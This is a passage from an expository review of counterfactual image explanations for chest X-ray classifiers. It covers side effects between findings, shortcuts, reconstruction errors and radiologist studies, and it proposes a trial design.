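| Counterfactual for | Effusion | Edema | Cardiomegaly |
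|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.46 |
| Edema | −0.91 | −1.00 | −0.51 |
| Cardiomegaly | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.00 |

The counterfactual for effusion lowers the edema score almost as much as it lowers the effusion score. It also makes the heart smaller, although the classifier doesn't use heart width for effusion. If the decoder changed each feature separately, the side effects involving cardiomegaly would disappear, and those between effusion and edema would shrink to −0.38. The remaining effect would accurately reflect the classifier, which does use some haze for effusion and some meniscus for edema.

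A search can eliminate the side effects by looking for the smallest change that lowers one score while holding the others fixed. In the version with two features and a decoder that changes them separately, using this search to lower the probability of effusion to 0.50 removes 52% of the meniscus and adds 8% to the haze. The added haze offsets the drop in the edema score caused by removing part of the meniscus. This makes the comparison between findings cleaner, but it also shows the reader a change unrelated to why the classifier reported effusion.

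The check works best on real films that the classifier rates positive for several findings, since a finding that is already absent can't disappear. Class scores are more informative than probabilities, which hardly change near 0 and 1. The table should also have a row for films that the generator has rebuilt without any intended change, to separate the counterfactual's side effects from reconstruction errors.

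Published results cover parts of such a table. In a supplement, *DiffExplainer* (Fang, Wu and colleagues) lists the scores for death and survival at each step of an example. The original image scored 0.10 for death and 0.11 for survival, and the plain reconstruction scored 0.12 for both. A shift toward death raised the death score to 0.67 and lowered the survival score to −0.30. A shift three times as large raised the death score to 0.88, while the survival score barely changed, at −0.33. This format suits the check, but death and survival are opposites, so one score should fall when the other rises. Effusion and edema can occur together, and a good counterfactual for one should leave the other unchanged.

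Xing and colleagues measured a different side effect by checking whether changing an effusion also changed the patient's apparent sex. In Attri-Net's prototypes, the planted text spread from cardiomegaly to edema, which suggests that changing one finding can also change another.

### Invisible changes and unchanged decisions

A counterfactual can reverse a classifier's decision through changes too small to see, as an adversarial attack does. Suppose a film has 256 by 256 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and changing a single pixel over the full range moves the class score by 0.02 on average. If the classifier responds linearly, changing all 65,536 pixels by 0.003, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by about 4. That is enough to take a probability from 0.88 to 0.12, yet each change is smaller than one step on a scale of 256 gray levels.

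Decoders make such changes harder but don't seem to rule them out, since latent shift produces spotty changes when its latent code is large. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that passes the classifier's gradient through the denoising steps of a diffusion model to keep out adversarial directions. The paper uses a later version of this method because the earlier one could still produce adversarial counterfactuals.

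A simple way to test whether a counterfactual removed visible fluid or only added noise that fools the classifier is to score the image with a second, separately trained classifier. Removing visible fluid should lower the second classifier's effusion score too, whereas noise tuned to the first classifier usually affects the second less. Some adversarial noise transfers between networks, so agreement between the two classifiers is supporting evidence, not proof.

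Counterfactual images can also fail in the opposite way, by looking realistic but leaving the classifier's decision unchanged, as about half of CycleGAN's images did. Developers can catch this by running the classifier on every altered image, as long as they also report how many images they had to reject.

A classifier's decision can also change before the method deliberately alters the film. Latent shift first compresses and rebuilds the film, and Cohen and colleagues measured how this step alone affects the predictions. The average prediction fell by 0.12 on films with a positive label and by 0.04 on films with a negative label. For one classifier, the average prediction for cardiomegaly fell from 0.53 to 0.40, so some films probably crossed the threshold of 0.50 without any shift. For another, the average for effusion fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

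The rebuilt films had evidently lost something the classifiers used. The difference map can't show what was lost, because it compares the shifted films with the rebuilt one, not with the original. If the autoencoder erases a small sign, the explanation omits it. A reader therefore needs to see the prediction for the rebuilt film alongside the prediction for the original.

### Lost devices and low resolution

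The generator by Singla and colleagues lost about half of the pacemakers and over a third of other hardware. They attribute part of this loss to an imperfect object detector. The detector's mistakes may explain less of the loss than they seem to, because the measure includes only images in which the detector had already found a device. An unchanged copy would therefore score 100%, however poor the detector was. The detector could still exaggerate the loss if it missed a device that the generator had only blurred, or if it had mistaken something else for a device in the original.

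Singla and colleagues worry that when a device in the original film is missing from the counterfactual, the counterfactual looks like a film of another patient. The device's disappearance may also have helped to reverse the classifier's decision. One remedy would be to copy the device into the counterfactual and rerun the classifier. If the decision stays reversed, losing the device wasn't necessary for the reversal.

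Low resolution is harder to fix. At 256 by 256 pixels, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimeters of a film 40 centimeters wide, which is too coarse to show a thin wire properly. The method by Singla and colleagues needs training batches that contain films from every probability bin. Larger images use more memory, so fewer fit in a batch, and the method would have to use fewer bins. The series of films would then change in abrupt steps.

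The classifier also takes images of 256 by 256 pixels, so its input lacks finer details. The low resolution makes the counterfactual harder for a radiologist to read, but it doesn't remove any evidence that the classifier could have used.

### Several valid counterfactuals for one film

In the worked example, removing half of the meniscus and none of the haze lowers the probability of effusion to 0.50. Removing a quarter of the meniscus and all of the haze also lowers it to 0.50, but this edit lowers the probability of edema from 0.67 to 0.35 as well. Both films would be valid counterfactuals once the probability of effusion fell just below 0.50. A reader who saw only the film without haze would wrongly conclude that haze was the main evidence for effusion.

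Choosing the smallest change favors the film that keeps its haze. But which change is smallest depends on the distance measure, and the available changes depend on the generator, including the size of its latent code.

The algorithm by Kelly and colleagues always returns the same image for the same settings, which include the distance measure, the shape of the edited area and the collection of positive images that supplies the brightness values. Changing these settings can change the result, and the algorithm can't use an appearance of the disease that is missing from the collection. Kelly and colleagues chose Euclidean distance because it worked slightly better than the other measures they considered easy to interpret.

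Another response is to show several counterfactuals. If shrinking the heart and changing a side marker each reverse the classifier's decision, a single image could show only the smaller heart, and the viewer would not see that the classifier also uses the marker as a shortcut. Bender and colleagues therefore want counterfactuals to be diverse as well as sparse, so that a person can see the different changes that might reverse the decision.

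### Shortcuts in the classifier or the generator

When a counterfactual changes something that isn't a sign of the disease, the change may reflect a fault in the classifier, or it may come from the generator. In 17 responses to the animations by Singla and colleagues, residents mentioned changes in density, contrast settings or other attributes unrelated to cardiomegaly. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these attributes as shortcuts. But residents made the same number of such comments about the animations from CycleGAN, which doesn't use the classifier. The changes could come from general differences between films with large and normal hearts, which any generator might learn.

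In the study by Cohen and colleagues, one of the two radiologists thought that a classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax just because the film showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. The classifier had an AUC of 0.78 for pneumothorax, but its maps hardly overlapped with the outlined areas, with an intersection over union between 0.01 and 0.03 for latent shift and for three gradient methods. The gradient methods don't use the autoencoder, so the autoencoder can't be the only reason for the poor overlap. Cohen and colleagues point out that the outlines could be wrong or the classifier could be responding to another disease.

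Making each change separately would give different results under the two explanations. Suppose a counterfactual for cardiomegaly shows a smaller heart and a darker film. The table gives invented probabilities of cardiomegaly from two classifiers, and the counterfactual would be valid for both.

| Change to the original film | Classifier that uses brightness | Classifier that uses heart size |
|---|---|---|
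| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Smaller heart | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Darker film | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.30 |

If just darkening the film reverses the classifier's decision, the classifier has a fault. If darkening has almost no effect, the generator probably added the darkness. This test is easy because darkening a film doesn't require a generator. Singla and colleagues used the same kind of test when they removed pacemakers from real films.

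Two of the newer methods can help with features that are harder to edit. The algorithm by Kelly and colleagues lets an auditor edit only the corner with a side marker, without a generator that could change other parts of the image. If editing the marker alone produces a diagnosis, the classifier is responding to something it should ignore. But the edit might be one that would never occur on a real film, so it doesn't prove that the classifier uses markers in practice. A generator that can change only the suspected feature, as Xing and colleagues' generator did with the beam direction, allows a more realistic test.

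With latent shift, one can also swap the classifier and keep the autoencoder. A change that appears for one classifier but not for another reflects a difference between the classifiers. If the change appears for all of them, they may share a shortcut, or the autoencoder may link the features.

Bender and colleagues approach the problem through correction. They ask a "teacher", who can be a human expert, whether each counterfactual has changed the feature that should determine the decision:

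1. If it has, the counterfactual is "true" and enters the training data with the new label.
2. If it hasn't, the counterfactual is "false" and enters the training data with the original label.
3. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the procedure starts again.

In one example, a classifier for blond hair has learned to associate blondness with women, because the training data contain few blond men. When the generator edits a picture of a woman to remove her blond hair, it sometimes produces a blond man instead. The classifier no longer detects blond hair, although the hair is still blond. A person can mark this counterfactual as false without knowing in advance that gender was the shortcut.

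With this procedure, it matters less whether the change came from the generator or the classifier, because if the decision reverses while the relevant feature stays the same, the classifier has made a mistake on that image either way. The procedure is less useful when both the relevant feature and the shortcut change. A counterfactual that removes the meniscus and a side marker would count as true, even though the classifier could still be using the marker as a shortcut.

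Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring the share of counterfactuals on the validation images that the teacher accepts. Validation accuracy can mislead because the validation images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images. Bender and colleagues report better results than competing methods on five datasets, especially with little data and strong shortcuts. One dataset consists of tissue samples in which staining and scanner differences reveal the hospital, a problem similar to the one in radiology. None of the five datasets contains chest X-rays.

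### Counterfactual images and the causes of disease

A counterfactual image provides evidence about the classifier but no evidence about what causes or cures a disease. For example, fluid in the pleural space causes a meniscus on a chest X-ray, and the meniscus may cause a classifier to report effusion. Erasing the meniscus from the image can change the classifier's output, but it has no effect on the fluid in the patient.

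The difference between changing the image and changing the patient is easy to overlook when the classifier predicts an outcome. Cohen and colleagues suggest using latent shift to find which features a model uses to predict death within five years. Because patients with pacemakers tend to have heart disease, such a model might predict a lower risk of death if someone erased the pacemaker from the image, even though removing the real one could kill the patient.

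Singla and colleagues set the desired classifier probability and then measured the heart in the image that the generator produced. Their experiment therefore shows how the requested probability affects the width of the generated heart. They describe the average change in the cardiothoracic ratio as the causal effect of that ratio on the classifier's task, but measuring that effect would require changing the heart's width alone and recording the classifier's new probability. They acknowledge that counterfactual reasoning is incomplete without a causal structure.

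Without that causal structure, the phrase "this patient without effusion" is ambiguous. Suppose heart failure has caused a patient's effusion and edema. Draining the effusion would leave the edema in place, while treating the heart failure could reduce both. The films taken after each intervention would look different, and the classifier's gradient contains no information about either intervention.

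## Studies with radiologists

In at least two studies, radiologists viewed both counterfactual images and saliency maps of chest X-rays. One study measured how well the radiologists understood the classifier, and the other measured how confident they were in its predictions.

### Residents' ratings of four explanations

Singla and colleagues recruited twelve radiology residents for an online survey about a classifier's decisions on cardiomegaly. They chose six films at random: two that the classifier had rated positive (a probability of at least 0.8), two borderline (0.4 to 0.6) and two negative (0.2 or less). For each film, the residents first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw the classifier's decision without an explanation, followed by three explanations in random order: a saliency map, a loop of two CycleGAN images, and a video, made with the researchers' own generator, of the film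 changing gradually from negative to positive.

The residents rated how strongly they agreed that they understood the system's assessment, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). At the end, they chose the explanation that had helped them most. Each mean in the table comes from 72 responses.

| | Understanding, mean (standard deviation) | Share choosing it as most helpful, from the paper's table |
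|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.14 (1.39) | 0.05 |
| Saliency map | 3.31 (1.13) | 0.18 |
| CycleGAN | 3.24 (1.19) | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual | 3.72 (0.97) | 0.24 |

Only the counterfactual differed significantly from no explanation (p = 0.018), but its lead of 0.41 over the saliency map was not significant. The published means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9 for that difference, so the counterfactual could be much easier to understand than the saliency map or no easier.

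The comparison with no explanation also has a weakness. The residents always saw that condition first, so they had looked at the film for longer by the time they saw the counterfactual. The analysis treats the 72 responses as independent, although they come from only twelve people. If some residents like videos more than others do, the p-value is too low.

The residents' comments help explain the ratings. In 23 responses, they described the saliency map as correct but incomplete, for example because it left out the border of the heart or the width of the chest. In 33 responses, they reported a better understanding with the counterfactual. "I think the AI looking at the borders makes sense", one resident wrote. CycleGAN's images scored higher for realism (4.55 compared with 4.24) and for looking like the same patient (4.51 compared with 4.14), although the residents often saw no change in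 them.

Singla and colleagues write that residents chose the counterfactual as most helpful in 57% of responses, but their table gives a mean of 0.24. The 57% is probably right. The residents picked one of four options, so the shares should add up to about 1. They add up to 0.96 with 0.57, but only 0.63 with 0.24. The table may show the average of all four shares by mistake, since that average is also 0.24 if the counterfactual's share is 0.57.

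A resident can feel that a classifier makes sense and still be wrong about how it works. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, most of them with clinicians, in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). In one, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a system's output. Singla and colleagues asked the residents for diagnoses but did not report how accurate those diagnoses were, so their study can't show whether the explanations led to better decisions.

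### Confidence in correct and incorrect predictions

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports an experiment from Cohen and colleagues' work on latent shift. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, read 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, effusion, lung opacity, mass and pneumothorax. For each finding, a classifier had reported it on all 40 X-rays and was wrong on 20.

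The radiologists saw each film twice, once with three saliency maps (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) and once with a latent shift animation and a heatmap of the changes. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher or lower their confidence was with the counterfactual than with the saliency maps.

| | Correct predictions | False positives |
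|---|---|---|
| All six findings | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Mass | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Atelectasis | +0.23 | −0.03 |

The overall increase in radiologists' confidence was significant for correct predictions (p = 0.01) but not for false positives (p = 0.57). More confidence in correct predictions is useful if it stops doctors from dismissing good advice. But to catch mistakes, radiologists have to become less confident in the classifier's predictions when it is wrong, and on average they didn't.

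Counterfactuals could still help if they widened the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions, but the gap grew by only 0.11 points. The margin of error, calculated from 240 ratings of each kind and the published standard deviations, is about 0.18 even if all the ratings are independent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counterfactuals made it easier to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

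Of the six findings, the gap grew most for masses, by 0.40. That increase could be due to chance, because it comes from 40 ratings of each kind and the largest of six results is more likely to be overstated. The margin of error is about 0.44 if those ratings varied as much as the rest. One example suggests how a counterfactual could expose an error. The classifier had mistaken a port, a device that doctors implant under the skin to give drugs, for a mass. The animation shrank the port, which made the mistake obvious.

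Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the films came from ChestX-ray14, an extended version of ChestX-ray8 with the same kind of text-mined labels. Some of the "false positives" may therefore show the finding, and a radiologist would be right to trust the classifier on those films.

### Trials that measured accuracy

Larger trials have tested whether explanations improve diagnoses, mostly with heatmaps. In a randomized trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which The Hospitalist reported on, 457 hospital clinicians read nine case descriptions with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure. The researchers assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see predictions alone.

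In a trial reported in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The trial also included deliberately biased models, and Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* quotes the researchers as concluding that the explanations did not help clinicians recognize these models.

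The trial is relevant to the problem of diseases that appear in the same place, because heart failure and pneumonia can both whiten the lower lungs in an image. But it measured how well clinicians diagnosed the patient, not whether they could tell from the heatmap which disease the model had detected. It also didn't include counterfactual images.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favorable result. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, either with AI predictions alone or with predictions and heatmaps. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on those without, was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.1 to 8.3 points. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain seems to come from fewer false alarms. The radiologists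 only had to decide whether a lesion was present, and knowing where to look may be most of what they needed for that.

Other results suggest that the prediction itself provides most of the benefit. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not significant, even though the neurosurgeons always saw the map last, which gave them an extra look at the scan. They switched to a wrong answer in 31% of the decisions they changed because of the map.

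A second look at the same images can also make a saliency map seem more useful than it is. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 images rose from 96.7% without Grad-CAM to 99.9% with it, but they always read the images without the map first. A fair comparison would also have them read the images a second time without the map.

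The evidence on catching errors is less encouraging. Six studies in the review explicitly tested the safety of explanations, for example by including wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions on mammograms. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions, even with added numerical information. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor saliency method can't explain this result.

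A reader may also fill in a feature that a saliency map doesn't specify. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* describes a photograph of a person with Noonan syndrome, a genetic condition. Clinicians who saw an explanation improved their predictions for this photograph more than those who saw only the AI's answer. A medical expert suggested that the saliency map had drawn attention to the slant of the eyes, a typical sign of the syndrome. The AI's answer was correct, but the map would have looked just as convincing if the AI had used some other feature around the eyes.

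### Preference and performance

Doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 220 physicians who read chest X-rays. The type of explanation affected both their diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they were unaware of the effect.

Many studies still measure opinions. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons about five additions to an AI's outlines of anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. Saliency maps had the lowest mean satisfaction score, 3.62 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for a map of the AI's certainty. One surgeon complained that a saliency map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident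 about its predictions".

This study concerned surgical anatomy, not the diagnosis of disease, and it didn't include counterfactual images. The surgeons rated mock-ups on a single still image, so they were judging the idea of a saliency map rather than the accuracy of a real one. Similar images from the training data scored almost as low (3.68) and came last when the surgeons ranked the options, which suggests that doctors won't necessarily welcome an explanation just because it uses comparison images.

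Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations by example, which they take to include counterfactuals. Their strongest evidence is *GANterfactual*, which compared counterfactual X-rays with LIME and relevance propagation. The 118 participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted the system more, but they were not medical experts. The review also cites a study in which 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but they saw similar cases rather than altered images. The review's list of counterfactual studies omits both experiments with radiologists described above.

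Studies of newer counterfactual generators often test only whether the images look real to doctors, not what they show about the classifier. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, for example, seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the generated image out of three retinal images.

### A trial on telling diseases apart

The residents in Singla and colleagues' study judged only cardiomegaly. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* covered six findings, but its readers reported their confidence in one stated prediction at a time. As far as the published descriptions show, readers in neither study had to tell from the explanation which of two overlapping diseases the classifier had detected.

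*GANterfactual* used a task that comes closer. Its participants had to predict the classifier's decisions and describe what they thought it paid attention to. The researchers could then check whether the participants had identified lung opacity, the feature that distinguished the two groups of training films. A trial for overlapping diseases could use a similar task and hide the name of the target class:

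1. Researchers select films on which radiologists agree that effusion and edema are both present in overlapping areas, and on which the classifier reports both.
2. For each film, they generate one explanation for effusion and one for edema.
3. They randomly assign each participating radiologist to saliency maps, difference maps, counterfactual images or no explanation.
4. The radiologist sees a film with one explanation and decides whether it is for effusion or edema.
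5. Across the radiologists in a group, each film appears equally often with each of its two explanations.

The film shows both findings, so readers can't work out the answer from the film alone and would score 50% by guessing. The group without explanations should also score about 50%. A higher score would mean that something other than the explanations reveals the answer. Difference maps come from the same generator as the counterfactual images but show only locations. If readers do better with the full images than with the maps, the visible features account for the improvement.

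The same radiologists should also judge a pair of findings in different places, such as effusion and cardiomegaly. If the saliency maps fail, the two scores together would help explain why.

| Effusion or edema | Effusion or cardiomegaly | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Well above 50% | The first two findings share a location |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The method is insensitive to class, or the classifier uses the same evidence for all three |
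| Well above 50% | Well above 50% | The maps differ enough for readers to separate the findings |

The trial would need more than twelve readers. If radiologists chose correctly 55% of the time with saliency maps and 70% with counterfactual images, each group would need about 160 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But answers from the same person tend to be related. If each radiologist judged 20 films and the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, each group would need about 470 answers, or 24 radiologists. Four groups would then need 96 radiologists, about as many as in the mammography experiment.

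A high score for counterfactual images wouldn't prove they are faithful to the classifier, since the generator might draw a textbook effusion regardless of the evidence the classifier uses. A second task could test for this with a planted shortcut. The researchers would add a faint texture at the costophrenic angle to most of the training films with effusion, train a classifier on the altered training set, and confirm that adding or removing the texture changes its predictions. They would train another classifier on unaltered films and confirm that it ignores the texture.

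Radiologists would then see explanations of both classifiers for the same films, all of which contain the texture, and decide whether each classifier had used a real sign of effusion. A saliency map would mark the costophrenic angle for both. A faithful counterfactual should remove the texture for the faulty classifier and the meniscus for the sound one. The researchers should count how often radiologists catch the faulty classifier and how often they wrongly reject the sound one, because a radiologist who rejected every classifier would catch every faulty one.

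Success on both tasks might still not lead to better diagnoses. In a final part, the radiologists would diagnose new films with the classifier's help, and its predictions for some films would be deliberately wrong. All groups should have the same time and number of looks at each film. The researchers should report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions, because an explanation that makes every prediction more convincing can raise overall accuracy while making errors harder to catch.
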